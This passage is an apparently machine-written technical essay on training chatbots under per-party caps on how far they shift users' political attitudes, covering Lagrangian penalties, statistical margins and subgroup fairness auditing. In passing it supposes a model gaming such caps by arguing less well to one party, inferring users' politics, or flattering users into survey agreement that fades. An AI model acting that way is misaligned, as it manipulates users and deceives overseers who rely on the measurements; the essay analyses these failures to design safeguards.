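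Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump AI got worse information than Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris AI. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, take this as a sign that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". If so, trying to persuade both camps could misinform one more than the other.

One possible explanation is that the fact-checking leaned left. Lin and colleagues used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to rate the claims. To check its ratings, they first compared them with those of three professional fact-checkers on 207 news stories. Perplexity's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, compared with 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves. They then showed 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans 80 of the AI's campaign statements with Perplexity's evaluations. The average response to each evaluation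 was agreement.

These checks make a large political bias in the ratings unlikely, but they don't rule one out. The crowd judged the evaluations after reading them, and a confident explanation may have persuaded people who would have rated the statements differently on their own. The average across both parties can also be favorable even when many members of one party disagree. The evidence would be more convincing if Republicans had rated the statements without seeing Perplexity's verdict and had found the same gap.

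Lin and colleagues also had 12 other models write an opening reply to the same participants' statements, and the pro-Trump replies were less accurate for every model, by about 49 points on average. But in the original conversations, the gap shrank from about 35 points in the AI's first message to about 9 in the fourth, according to the regression estimates, mostly because the pro-Trump AI became more accurate. And when the AI argued for or against legalizing psychedelics in Massachusetts, the two sides were about equally accurate.

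So arguing against a liberal position doesn't necessarily make a model inaccurate. The inaccuracy may come from the candidates' records, what the models learned about them, or how much the models improvised before the user raised anything specific. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a model that corrects one camp truthfully will do the same for the other.

The developer could fact-check the claims directed at each camp and reduce the reward for false ones. This addresses the objection better than limiting movement would, because false claims could still produce the smaller shift.

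### Unequal penalties for misinformation

Social media companies have faced a similar dispute. Twitter suspended more Trump supporters than Biden supporters after the 2020 election, and many conservatives saw this as bias. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Conservatives were more likely to have lost their accounts, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true even when only Republicans rated the sites' quality. A politically neutral rule against sharing such links would therefore have penalized conservatives more often.

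Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) similarly found that Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. In this program, users of X (formerly Twitter) write notes correcting misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

These studies answer the objection about the answer key unusually well, because the judgments came partly or wholly from people on the side that fared worse. They show that a neutral rule can produce unequal results, but not that any company's enforcement was neutral, since a biased rule could produce the same ratio.

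An attitude-change reward that corrects one camp more than another seems easier to justify than unequal suspensions, because a correction leaves the user better informed, while a suspension takes something away. But a platform suspends users for posts they have already chosen to share. A model in training can raise its reward by steering toward whichever errors are easiest to correct, and the developer picks the topics. The difference in outcomes between camps then reflects the developer's choices as well as the users' errors.

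The evidence on these questions also comes from fewer independent groups than there are studies. David Rand co-wrote both papers on penalties, the experiments on conspiracy theories and election denial, and the *Nature* study of candidates. This overlap makes replications by other teams, such as Nyhan's, more valuable, but it isn't a reason to doubt the results.

### Telling correction from skew

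A developer could use mirrored topics to test whether a model corrects both camps equally. For each question on which B is 30 points from the answer and A is 10, the test would include one on which A is 30 points away and B is 10. If B shifts 9 points on the first question and A shifts 9 on the second, distance is a good explanation for the imbalance. If A shifts only 3, either the model argues less effectively against A's errors or A is less willing to accept correction.

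Mirrored topics are useful for testing even when they would be a poor basis for training, because a test needs comparable errors on each side, regardless of how often each side makes them. Matching the strength of the evidence is the hard part, because one error may be much easier to refute than another of the same size.

The developer can also compare uptake by dividing each camp's shift by its error. But average errors can mislead. If the answer is 70 and half of a camp starts at 50 and half at 90, the camp's average error is zero even though every member is 20 points off. A better method compares members of the two camps who started at the same rating. Each starting rating needs its own control group to account for regression to the mean.

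Uptake is hard to estimate for a camp that is already close to the answer. Suppose the standard error of each camp's shift is 1 point. The standard error of uptake is then about 3 percentage points for B, which starts with an error of 30 points, and 10 percentage points for A, which starts with an error of 10. Even a difference between 30% uptake in A and 10% in B would fall just short of statistical significance. A developer who finds no clear difference in uptake may have too few users whose beliefs were wrong by enough to reveal one.

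If uptake differs between the camps, the developer still has to find out why. Asking people before the conversation how certain they are would show whether certainty accounts for the difference. Fact-checking the replies each camp received would show whether the model gave one camp worse evidence.

The developer could have a panel from each party review the answer key, then keep only the questions whose answers both panels accept. But this would remove questions about the errors most concentrated in one party. If only 27% of Republicans accept that human activity is the main cause of climate change, a representative Republican panel would probably reject that answer, and the developer would drop the question because so many people are wrong about it.

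The panels could instead agree on how to settle a question before they know the answer, for example by naming data or experts that both would trust. This borrows from fair-procedure standards and allows the answer key to include answers that one party dislikes. It would work better for crime rates or the cost of a tax than for climate change, where most people already know which answer the experts will give.

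## Limits on the average shift of each party's users

A developer who adds up attitude change can still rule out the most lopsided results by setting a per-party cap, which limits how far conversations may move the average supporter of each party. The model then earns as much reward as it can within the limit:

$$\max_\theta \; \bar{R}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tau_g(\theta)| \le c \;\text{ for every camp } g$$

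Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal settings, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward per user, $\tau_g$ is the group effect in camp $g$ and $c$ is the cap. The bars around $\tau_g$ mean that the cap applies in both directions, so it also limits backfire.

### The price of a limit

In the earlier two-camp model, the AI divides one unit of effort between camp A, with a responsiveness of 8, and camp B, with a responsiveness of 4. Without a cap, A moves 7.16 points and B moves 1.79, which adds up to 8.94. (With equal camps, this sum is twice the average reward per user.)

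Now suppose neither camp is allowed to move more than 4 points. Moving A by 4 points takes a quarter of the effort, and the remaining three-quarters moves B by 3.46. The sum of the two shifts falls to 7.46, while net displacement toward B's side falls from 2.68 points to 0.27.

Training algorithms push a single number upward, so the developer has to build the limit into that number. The standard way is a Lagrangian, which subtracts a charge for movement beyond the cap:

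$$L = s_A + s_B - \lambda_A (s_A - 4) - \lambda_B (s_B - 4)$$

Each multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the sum would rise if the cap on that camp were loosened slightly. When A is at the cap, moving it one more point would take effort that currently moves B by 0.29 points. Loosening the cap on A slightly would therefore raise the sum by 0.71 points per point of cap, so A's multiplier is 0.71. B's multiplier is zero because B stays below 4 points anyway.

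With these values, a one-point shift in camp A adds 0.29 to the training signal and a one-point shift in camp B adds 1, so the cap in effect reduces the reward for persuading camp A.

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the developer finds it in a loop:

1. Train the model at the current price.
2. Measure each camp's shift against its control group.
3. Raise a camp's price if it moved further than the cap allows, and lower it if the camp moved less, but never below zero.

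If the price rises by 0.1 for every point over the limit, the example settles quickly:

| Round | Price on A | Shift in A | Shift in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.16 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 5.27 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 4.23 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 4.00 | 3.46 |

This assumes that the model adjusts fully before each change in the penalty and that the developer measures shifts exactly. Real training changes the model and the penalty together, using noisy estimates, so A could exceed the limit for some time.

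A developer could skip the loop and fix the penalty at 0.71, but the right penalty depends on how people respond. If A's responsiveness were 10 instead of 8, A would move 5.85 points at a penalty of 0.71, well over the cap.

### Three kinds of cap

The absolute cap discussed so far limits each camp's shift separately. A developer could instead cap the difference between the two shifts, or cap net displacement. The last column of the table shows what happens when the reward moves both camps in the same direction, as it would for a campaign seeking support for a proposal.

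| Limit | Shift in A | Shift in B | Sum | Net displacement, camps move toward each other | Net displacement, both move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.16 | 1.79 | 8.94 | 2.68 | 4.47 |
| At most 4 points in each camp | 4.00 | 3.46 | 7.46 | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| Difference of at most 2 points | 5.09 | 3.09 | 8.17 | 1.00 | 4.09 |
| No difference | 3.58 | 3.58 | 7.16 | 0 | 3.58 |

Requiring the two camps to move equally reduces the reward by a fifth. Equal movement results when 0.6 is subtracted from the reward for each point of movement in A and added to the reward for each point in B, so a point counts for 0.4 in A and 1.6 in B. The model would then receive four times as much reward for moving someone in B, the resistant camp, as for moving someone in A by the same amount. An absolute cap never adds a bonus for movement in either camp.

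When the camps are equal in size and move toward each other, capping the difference at 2 points is the same as capping net displacement at 1. The two caps are not equivalent when the camps differ in size. In the earlier example, where 70% of users are in camp A and both camps are equally responsive, equal movement shifts the average 1.70 points toward B's side. To keep the average still, A can move only 2.36 points while B moves 5.51, and the average reward falls from 4.57 to 3.31.

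The caps also have different effects when both camps move up. An absolute cap and a cap on the difference do little in that case, since the population still moves by more than 3.5 points. A cap on net displacement would limit this movement, but with this reward the displacement is the average reward, so the developer would be capping what the model is trained to increase. It also wouldn't determine how the movement is split between the camps. With a displacement cap of 1 point, the model could move both camps by 1 point, or one camp by 2 and the other not at all.

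An absolute cap suits a developer worried about how much the AI influences anyone, a difference cap suits one worried about unequal movement, and a displacement cap suits one worried about elections. All three also limit shifts toward a well-supported answer, so they can hold back a party whose users start further from it.

### A margin for noise

The developer only has estimates of each camp's shift. Suppose that in each party 2,000 users talk with the trained model and 2,000 with a control version, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of a party's shift is

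$$15\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2{,}000} + \tfrac{1}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.47$$

To be 95% confident that the true shift is below 4, the developer needs a measured shift at least 1.645 standard errors lower, which means below about 3.2. Larger samples shrink this margin:

| Users per party in each version | Margin for one party's shift | Highest measured shift that passes a cap of 4 | Margin for the difference between parties |
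|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.56 | 2.44 | 2.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.78 | 3.22 | 1.10 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.35 |

With 2,000 users per party in each version, a developer can't confirm that the two parties' average shifts differ by less than 1 point, because even if the measured shifts were identical, the true difference could be 1.1 points in either direction.

The margin also reduces the reward. A model whose true shift is 3.2 points passes only about half the time. For a model to pass about 80% of the time in each party, its true shift has to be around 2.8 points in both. The two shifts then add up to 5.6 instead of 7.46, and more than a third of the effort goes unused.

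Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built a margin of this kind into training. Their limit applied to harmful replies, which a separate model scored. The method splits the data in two and trains on one part, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average harm score to make the limit harder to meet. It then tests the finished model once on the other part. If the upper end of the confidence interval exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model.

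The separate test matters because developers check the limit repeatedly during training. A developer who tests many versions that all sit exactly at the cap, and releases any version that passes, will probably release one that passed by chance, just as making many comparisons between groups produces false positives. Chittepu and colleagues widen the margin during training for this reason.

In 30 trials with a small model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. But the guarantee covers only the harm model's scores, which can be wrong. A developer who capped attitude change would need to run the final test on real users' answers, not predicted ones. The guarantee also assumes that people ask the same kinds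 of questions after release as they did in training, but political conversation changes quickly around an election.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares guarantees that hold with high probability to weaker ones that hold on average. The weaker kind gives the model more freedom but allows occasional violations. A developer could accept that, but the stricter kind seems more suitable for a cap on political influence, because an occasional violation might coincide with an election.

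### Constrained training in practice

Nobody appears to have published a training run that caps the average attitude change among each party's users, although a company could have done one privately. In the closest published run, Phan and colleagues balanced a model's replies on left- and right-coded subjects but did not measure users' opinions. The evidence on whether such caps would work therefore comes from methods built for other purposes.

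*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used an adjustable penalty to make a chatbot helpful while limiting harm. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. Paid annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a "cost model" on the harmlessness judgments. During the chatbot's training, the penalty for harm rose when the cost model's average score was too high and fell when the chatbot was safe enough.

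After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The changing penalty can't be credited with the whole drop, because the researchers also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. In a more informative comparison within the first round, they tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the changing one. The extreme penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) has since proposed a fixed penalty again.

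Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to be safe, but this was too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average harm score instead. A cap on each party's average shift has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit the shift for any particular user or conversation.

Dai and colleagues adjusted the penalty weight using a moving average of harm scores. A moving average would also be useful for attitude change, because a single batch of survey answers provides very little information. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) describes a similar procedure that adjusts the logarithm of the penalty weight, which keeps the weight above zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the tradeoff while the model writes its reply. A developer might then be able to tighten a cap before an election without retraining the model.

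These methods can take a lot of computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF requires training three models, one to predict reward, one to predict cost and one to write the replies. A per-party cap might need only two, because the reward and the cost are both how far a reply moves a user. One model could predict that shift, and the developer would multiply the prediction by one minus the penalty weight for that user's party.

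A cap stated in points works less well with preference optimization, which trains only on which of two replies is better. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that their preference stage may have added so little persuasion partly because ranking replies doesn't directly maximize the average change in attitude. Rankings alone also don't show when a party's users have moved 4 points on average.

### Training for the group that does worst

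A developer could train the model to do as well as possible for the group with the worst result, instead of capping the camp that moves most. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The algorithm gives more weight to whichever group has had the largest errors so far. Compared with ordinary preference optimization, it improved the worst country's results and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues warn that concentrating on the worst group can lower average performance, and that the method helps little when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

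Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed why the problem arises. They trained a single reward model on the judgments of two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's preferences correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. They fixed much of the problem by using a separate reward model for each group and training for the worse-off group. On all three datasets, the smaller group's results were at least 10 percentage points better than with a single reward model trained at ten to one, although each test used only 50 questions.

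If a model that predicts attitude change learns mostly from the larger party's users, its predictions for the smaller party may be poor. Training would then keep the smaller party's predicted shift under the cap, but the real shift could still exceed it.

In the two-camp model, training for the worst-off camp means making the smaller shift as large as possible, which again shifts each camp by 3.58 points. *MPO* (2025) explains that such training maximizes a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that sum as small as possible. Here the weights are 20% on A and 80% on B, the same four-to-one ratio as under forced equality.

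The two approaches differ when one camp reaches the rewarded position and can't move further. Suppose B reaches it after moving 1 point. Forced equality would limit A to 1 point as well. Training for the worst-off camp would also move B by 1 point, but would leave enough effort to move A by up to 7.75 points.

A more basic problem with borrowing these methods is that a larger shift in political attitude isn't obviously good for the people who shift. Ramesh, Chakraborty and their colleagues wanted every group to get replies that suit it, so a higher score was good for the group. Applied to attitude change, a method designed to help the worst-served group would put the most pressure on whichever party resists most. That might be defensible if the reward counts corrections of false beliefs, but it seems hard to justify if the reward counts support for a campaign's proposal.

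### Lessons from targeting and social networks

Economists have studied a similar problem in deciding who should receive a treatment, such as a training program. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) warns that a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. It proposes discarding any rule if another rule is better for one group and no worse for the other, then choosing the fairest remaining rule.

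In an invented example, message X moves camp A by 8 points and camp B by 4, message Y moves them by 6 and 5, and message Z moves both by 3. A cap that allows no difference between the camps would permit only Z. The approach in *Fair Policy Targeting* would discard Z, because Y moves both camps further, and then choose Y over X because its effects are more even. Like worst-group training, this approach makes sense only if shifting attitudes is a benefit. Someone who thinks the AI should have little political influence would prefer Z.

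Computer scientists have worked on fairness in influence maximization, the task of choosing a few people in a social network to start spreading a message so that it reaches as many others as possible. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) lists HIV prevention among the uses and describes several fairness standards. Demographic parity requires the message to reach similar shares of each group. A diversity constraint requires it to reach at least as many of each group's members as it would if the group had its proportional share of the starting people and spread the message only among its own members.

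The diversity constraint suggests a limit that the other methods don't offer. In the two-camp model, each camp's fair share is half the effort, which moves A by 5.66 points and B by 2.83. A rule that neither camp may get a smaller shift than that would force an even split, and the sum would be 8.49, only 5% below the maximum. A could still move 5.66 points, because the rule sets only a minimum and doesn't correct for A's greater responsiveness. But the rule would prevent the model from shifting effort away from B to get easier gains in A.

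Fairness requirements make the network problem harder to solve. Ordinary influence maximization has diminishing returns, so an algorithm that keeps adding the best next person does well. According to *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (2019), diversity constraints remove this property. *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization* (2023) cites a proof that even a good approximation is infeasible for one version of the problem, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) offers methods that reach roughly 63% of the best possible result for the worst-off group when the groups have no connections, but for two groups in general they guarantee only about half of that.

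Chatbot training doesn't involve choosing people in a network, so these results don't apply to it directly. But they show that an easy problem can become hard when its solution has to be fair to groups, even if the fairness rule is simple.

### Movement that an average hides

Opposite shifts among a party's supporters can cancel out, so a cap on the party's average shift may not limit them. Suppose half of the supporters rate a proposal 20 and half rate it 80, and the AI is rewarded for moderating opinions. If it moves everyone 10 points toward the middle, the average stays at 50, and the AI stays within the cap even though every supporter's rating has changed.

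The developer could instead count movement toward whatever position the reward favors for each person, which gives an average of 10 here. But then people who move away from that position can offset those who move toward it. In the earlier example of the harsher style, one party moved only 3.6 points on average because a fifth of its supporters moved away, so its shift would stay under a cap of 4.

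A better limit would cover the whole distribution, not only its average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a 2026 method, RAD, that does this for harm scores. For attitudes, the developer could require the spread of ratings in each party to stay close to the spread in its control group. This would detect the party whose ratings collapsed toward the middle, but not two people who swapped opinions.

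Averaging over topics creates the same gap. If a party's users move 13 points on abortion and 1 point on each of three minor issues, their average shift is only 4 points. The developer can set a cap for each topic, but the shift on each topic is then estimated from fewer answers, so each cap needs a wider margin.

Small shifts can also add up. In the *Science* study, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If attitudes fade at a steady rate, about 81% of a shift survives each week. Someone who moved 1 point in a weekly conversation would then level off about 5 points from where they started, even though each conversation was well within a cap of 4. (Later conversations on the same topic may have less effect than the first, which would lower this figure.)

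To keep the lasting shift under 4 points, a developer would have to cap the shift from each weekly conversation at about 0.76 points. With 2,000 users per party in each version, the margin for noise is 0.78 points, which is more than the cap, so a model would pass only if its measured shift were slightly negative. Measuring the accumulated shift after several months is more practical, but the developer would not learn until then whether the model broke the limit.

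If the developer compares each new version of a model only with the one before it, small shifts can add up to more than the cap allows. With a cap of 4 points, three releases that each shift a party's users by an average of 3 points all stay under the cap, but together they shift those users by 9. The control group therefore has to keep using the original model, or at least one from before the developer began to reward attitude change.

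### Party labels and unequal treatment

A per-party cap works only if the developer knows which party each user supports. Wrong guesses make the camps look more alike, which can hide a violation. Suppose an AI that argues for a proposal moves camp A by 4.5 points and camp B by 2 in the same direction, and the developer guesses each user's camp correctly 80% of the time. The users labelled A will move 4.0 points on average, so the AI will appear to meet a cap of 4 points even though it moved camp A by more than that.

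Chakraborty and colleagues grouped users by their judgments, without using labels. The algorithm assigned each user to whichever of two reward models fitted that user's choices better, retrained both models, and repeated the process. After four rounds it had sorted every user correctly. But the researchers had built the two groups to want different things, and supporters of different parties overlap much more in what they want. An algorithm that sorted users by how they respond to persuasion might separate persuadable people from stubborn ones, with members of both parties in each group.

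Asking users is more accurate, but it gives the developer a record of their politics. A model that receives this information can use it to treat the parties differently. Ramesh and colleagues put the group's name in the prompt, which makes sense when the aim is to give each group what it prefers. A developer who wants equal treatment should use the party label only to calculate the reward and keep it out of the conversation.

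Even then, a model trained under a cap could learn to infer which side a user is on from clues in their questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the framing or tone of a question can reveal a user's position, as when someone asks why supposed experts lie about climate change.

The model could most simply comply with a cap by arguing less well with one party's supporters. Suppose it can tailor its replies to each camp and has one unit of effort available for each. Without a cap, it uses all of that effort, and A's users move 8 points while B's move 4. With a cap of 4, it can keep its best arguments for B's users and use only a quarter of the available effort on A's. Both camps then move 4 points, so the surveys look balanced, but A's users have received weaker arguments because of their politics.

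A cap on the average shift therefore needs a separate check on how the AI treats each side's users. The developer could run scripted conversations like Timoneda's and compare how thorough and accurate the replies to each side are. The developer could also give everyone the same replies, which would rule out meeting the cap by treating the two sides differently. The cap would then change which arguments all users hear.

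### Answers that people or models can distort

People may change their survey answers once they know how the answers will be used. Suppose activists in camp A don't want the AI to change their party's attitudes. If 5% of A's respondents falsely report moving 40 points, they add 2 points to the average, and the cap takes effect when the real shift is only about 2 points. Subtracting the control group's shift removes this false movement if activists exaggerate just as much after talking with the control version. But the persuasive version may be easy to recognize, which would let activists exaggerate only after talking with that one.

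The model could also learn to change users' survey answers without changing their attitudes. If the reward and the cap use the same survey, hiding movement in A would gain the model little, because the hidden movement would not be rewarded either. The model would have a stronger incentive to inflate movement in B, especially under a cap on the difference, where each point in B earns a bonus. It might flatter B's users into polite agreement that lasts only until they complete the survey.

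Phan and colleagues used one language model to judge replies during training and a different one to report the results, so that the trained model couldn't score well just by suiting its training judge. A developer could similarly test the cap with survey questions worded differently from those used in training, some asked weeks later. Polite agreement would probably fade by then, but so would much real persuasion.

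### Who chooses the number

The 4-point cap doesn't follow from the mathematics. If an AI argues for a proposal that one party likes, that party's leaders will want a high cap or none, and the other party's leaders will want one close to zero. The developer also has an interest in a looser cap, since it means more reward. The cap's shadow price measures that interest. If a developer published a shadow price of 0.71, outsiders would know that it stood to gain 0.71 units of reward from each extra point of influence over camp A.

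A citizens' assembly, which Phan and colleagues suggest as a guide for a model's political views, could also choose a cap. Another option is to base the cap on how far people move in a well-run discussion, which could justify unequal caps. If deliberation moves party A's users by 6 points and party B's by 2, caps of 6 and 2 would permit the outcome of a fair procedure, while a cap of 4 for both would forbid it. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using deliberative polls as a training target, but a ceiling is less demanding than a target because the model gets no reward for reaching it.

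Whoever sets the cap also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that a party moved less than 4 points, then the measured shift in the earlier example must be below 3.2. If an auditor instead has to show with the same confidence that the party moved more than 4, the developer can release a model with a measured shift of almost 4.8. The choice changes the effective limit by more than a point and a half, and people could easily overlook it if the rule gave only the 4-point cap.

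### Rewarding no change at all

Limits on each party's average shift restrain a reward that the developer chose to use, so it may be simpler to reward the model for leaving attitudes alone.

A penalty for any change in attitude would encourage a model to say nothing informative, because that is the surest way to avoid changing anyone's mind. It would also penalize a model for correctly answering a factual question if the answer surprised the user. Phan and colleagues report that rewarding balanced framing on its own similarly pushes a model toward hedging, refusals and noncommittal answers. When they gave Claude models a system prompt that Anthropic wrote to encourage even-handedness, the replies became more balanced, but their helpfulness fell by about as much as their balance improved.

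The developer could instead ignore attitudes during training. This removes the incentive to persuade, but users' opinions can still change. In the DeliberationBench experiment, ordinary chatbots changed people's views without being instructed to. Someone would have to measure such changes to find out whether they favored one party.

A better option is to reward something else, such as helpfulness, and penalize attitude change only when a party's supporters move further than the cap. Dai and colleagues did something similar, but penalized harm instead of attitude change. The developer would still need the control groups, the margins and the checks on treatment. But the model would earn no reward for persuading anyone, so it would have much less incentive to find ways around the limit. The drawback is that a developer who wanted to correct false beliefs or reduce polarization could not train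 the model to get better at it.

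## How limits by party can hide movement in smaller groups

A cap on each party's average shift doesn't limit what happens to groups within the party. Suppose an AI talks with equal numbers of young and older supporters of two parties and moves their opinions of a proposal like this:

| | Young | Older | Party average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Republicans | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Age average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

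All four groups have moved 6 points, but a developer who checks the averages by party and by age will find no movement.

Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories such as "accept" and "reject". The classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, even though it rejects every black woman.

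Limits on party and age averages can even encourage this pattern. Suppose the developer rewards moderation, and young Democrats and older Republicans start below the middle of the scale while the other two groups start above it. All the movement in the table then earns a reward. If the developer also requires the average shift to be zero in each party and each age group, this is the only pattern of group shifts left. When young Democrats move up, older Democrats have to move down by the same amount to keep their party's average shift at zero. Young Republicans have to move down to keep the average shift for young people at zero, and older Republicans then have to move up. A reward for movement toward one fixed position wouldn't encourage this pattern, because the gains and losses would cancel.

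### Voters in close districts

Shifts that cancel out in a survey may not cancel out in an election. Suppose a fifth of a party's voters live in close districts and move 5 points toward the other party, while the rest move 1.25 points away from it. The party's average shift is zero:

$$0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1.25 = 0$$

In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, a one-point difference in candidate preference was associated with a difference of about one percentage point in vote choice. If the same ratio holds here and the party's supporters are half of the voters in a close district, 2.5% of the district's voters switch parties. This changes the margin by 5 points, which could decide the seat. In safe districts, the party's margin grows by only 1.25 points, so it gains no seats there.

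This can happen even if the model has no information about where people live. Close districts may differ from safe ones in age, income or industry, so an argument about factory closures, for example, could persuade people in close districts and put off people in safe ones.

### A search for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues proposed applying the limit to a very large class of groups instead of a few named ones. Their method has four steps:

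1. Choose which traits to protect and a rule for building groups from them. One rule joins traits with "and", as in "Republican and over 50 and rural". A broader rule gives each trait a weight and makes a group of everyone whose total is above some cutoff.
2. Measure each group's violation, which is its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. In the example above, black women are a quarter of the population and have an acceptance rate of 0% instead of 50%, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.
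3. Decide how large a violation to allow.
4. Train the classifier as a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. The auditor searches for the group with the largest violation, averaged over the learner's classifiers so far. If that violation is above the limit, the auditor adds a penalty for the group, and the learner picks again.

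This is similar to the loop that adjusts the penalty on each party's cap, except that the auditor also chooses the groups, so the developer never has to list them all. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from every round. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to save many versions and assign each conversation to one of them at random.

For attitude change, the violation would be

$$p_g \times |\tau_g - \tau|$$

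where $p_g$ is the group's share of users, $\tau_g$ is its group effect and $\tau$ is the average effect over everyone. In the table above, this is 0 for each party and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for young Democrats.

Multiplying each group's departure from the average by its share of users stops the auditor from flagging tiny groups whose results are mostly noise. But a limit of 0.5 would allow a group with half of all users to depart from the average by 1 point, a group with a tenth by 5 points, or a group with a hundredth by 50. If the two parties are equally large, the voters in close districts are a tenth of the electorate, so their 5-point shift would just pass if the other party doesn't move. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) deals with a similar problem by also reporting the worst group's error without weighting it by size.

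### Why the auditor's job is hard

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such violations is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in machine learning theory. An algorithm for that problem takes a set of people with yes-or-no labels and a class of simple rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip, the algorithm has to find one that also beats a coin flip. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly.

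The two problems are equivalent because membership in a group whose acceptance rate differs from the average helps predict the classifier's decisions, and any rule that predicts those decisions better than chance picks out such a group. In the example, knowing only a person's race or only their gender doesn't help predict whether the classifier accepts them. But the rule "accept black men and reject everyone else" matches its decisions for three of the four groups, or 75% of people.

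Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can always solve weak agnostic learning in a reasonable time as the number of traits grows, even if the groups only join traits with "and". So no fast auditor can be certain to find a violation whenever one exists. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method with guarantees for a variant of the problem, but also proves strong limits on extending it to richer classes of groups.

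This is often less of a problem in practice, because the proof concerns the worst case and common methods such as logistic regression often work well on real data. A method that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit that dataset. When there are few traits, a computer can quickly check every group. Ten yes-or-no traits make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, including the group of everyone, because a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait. Fifty traits would make about 7 × 10²³, far too many to check.

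When there are too many groups to check, an audit that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists, because the auditor may have missed one. Any violation the auditor does find is real, apart from sampling error.

### What happened on real data

Kearns and colleagues tested their method on data about 1,994 US communities. The classifier predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, and the limit applied to false positives, meaning low-crime communities labelled high-crime. The auditor could build groups from 18 traits, mostly related to race. Always guessing "low crime" would give an error rate of about 30%. The method produced a range of classifiers, from one with about 12% error and a worst violation of 0.025 to one with about 21% error and no violation that the auditor could find. Removing all detectable violations therefore roughly halved the classifier's advantage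 over always guessing "low crime".

Most of the improvement required a smaller increase in error than that. In a second paper on these data (Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*), the same team reduced the worst violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while error rose from 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, this would reduce a 26-point gap in false-positive rates to less than 5 points.

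The second paper also tested whether limits on single traits, such as race or gender, were enough. On three of four datasets, these limits left much larger violations in subgroups than the full method did. On the fourth, which concerned law students and the bar exam, they worked almost as well. So fairness gerrymandering can happen unintentionally, but it doesn't always.

On data about adults' incomes, the results were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds of training. In a simpler test on the crime data, the researchers based groups only on the shares of white and black residents, so they could measure 400 groups directly. At first the classifier produced more false positives for mostly white communities. By the seventh round it produced more for mostly black ones, and by the thirteenth it had switched back. The violations then shrank, and after about 1,300 rounds none was above 0.0028.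 If a chatbot behaved similarly, a developer who stopped training too early could release a model skewed in the opposite direction from the original.

The datasets had only about 400 to 2,000 records, and the researchers measured fairness on the same records they used for training. Fairness violations could be larger among people outside those records.

### From decisions to caused shifts

An auditor can read a classifier's decisions directly, but has to estimate each group's shift in attitude by comparing treated members with controls from the same group. Auditing then becomes a search for groups with unusual treatment effects. Kearns and colleagues didn't design their auditing method for this, but it needs only a small adaptation.

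Suppose a random half of users talk with the trained model and the other half talk with a control version. The developer takes the change in each user's rating, $d_i$, and converts it into a score:

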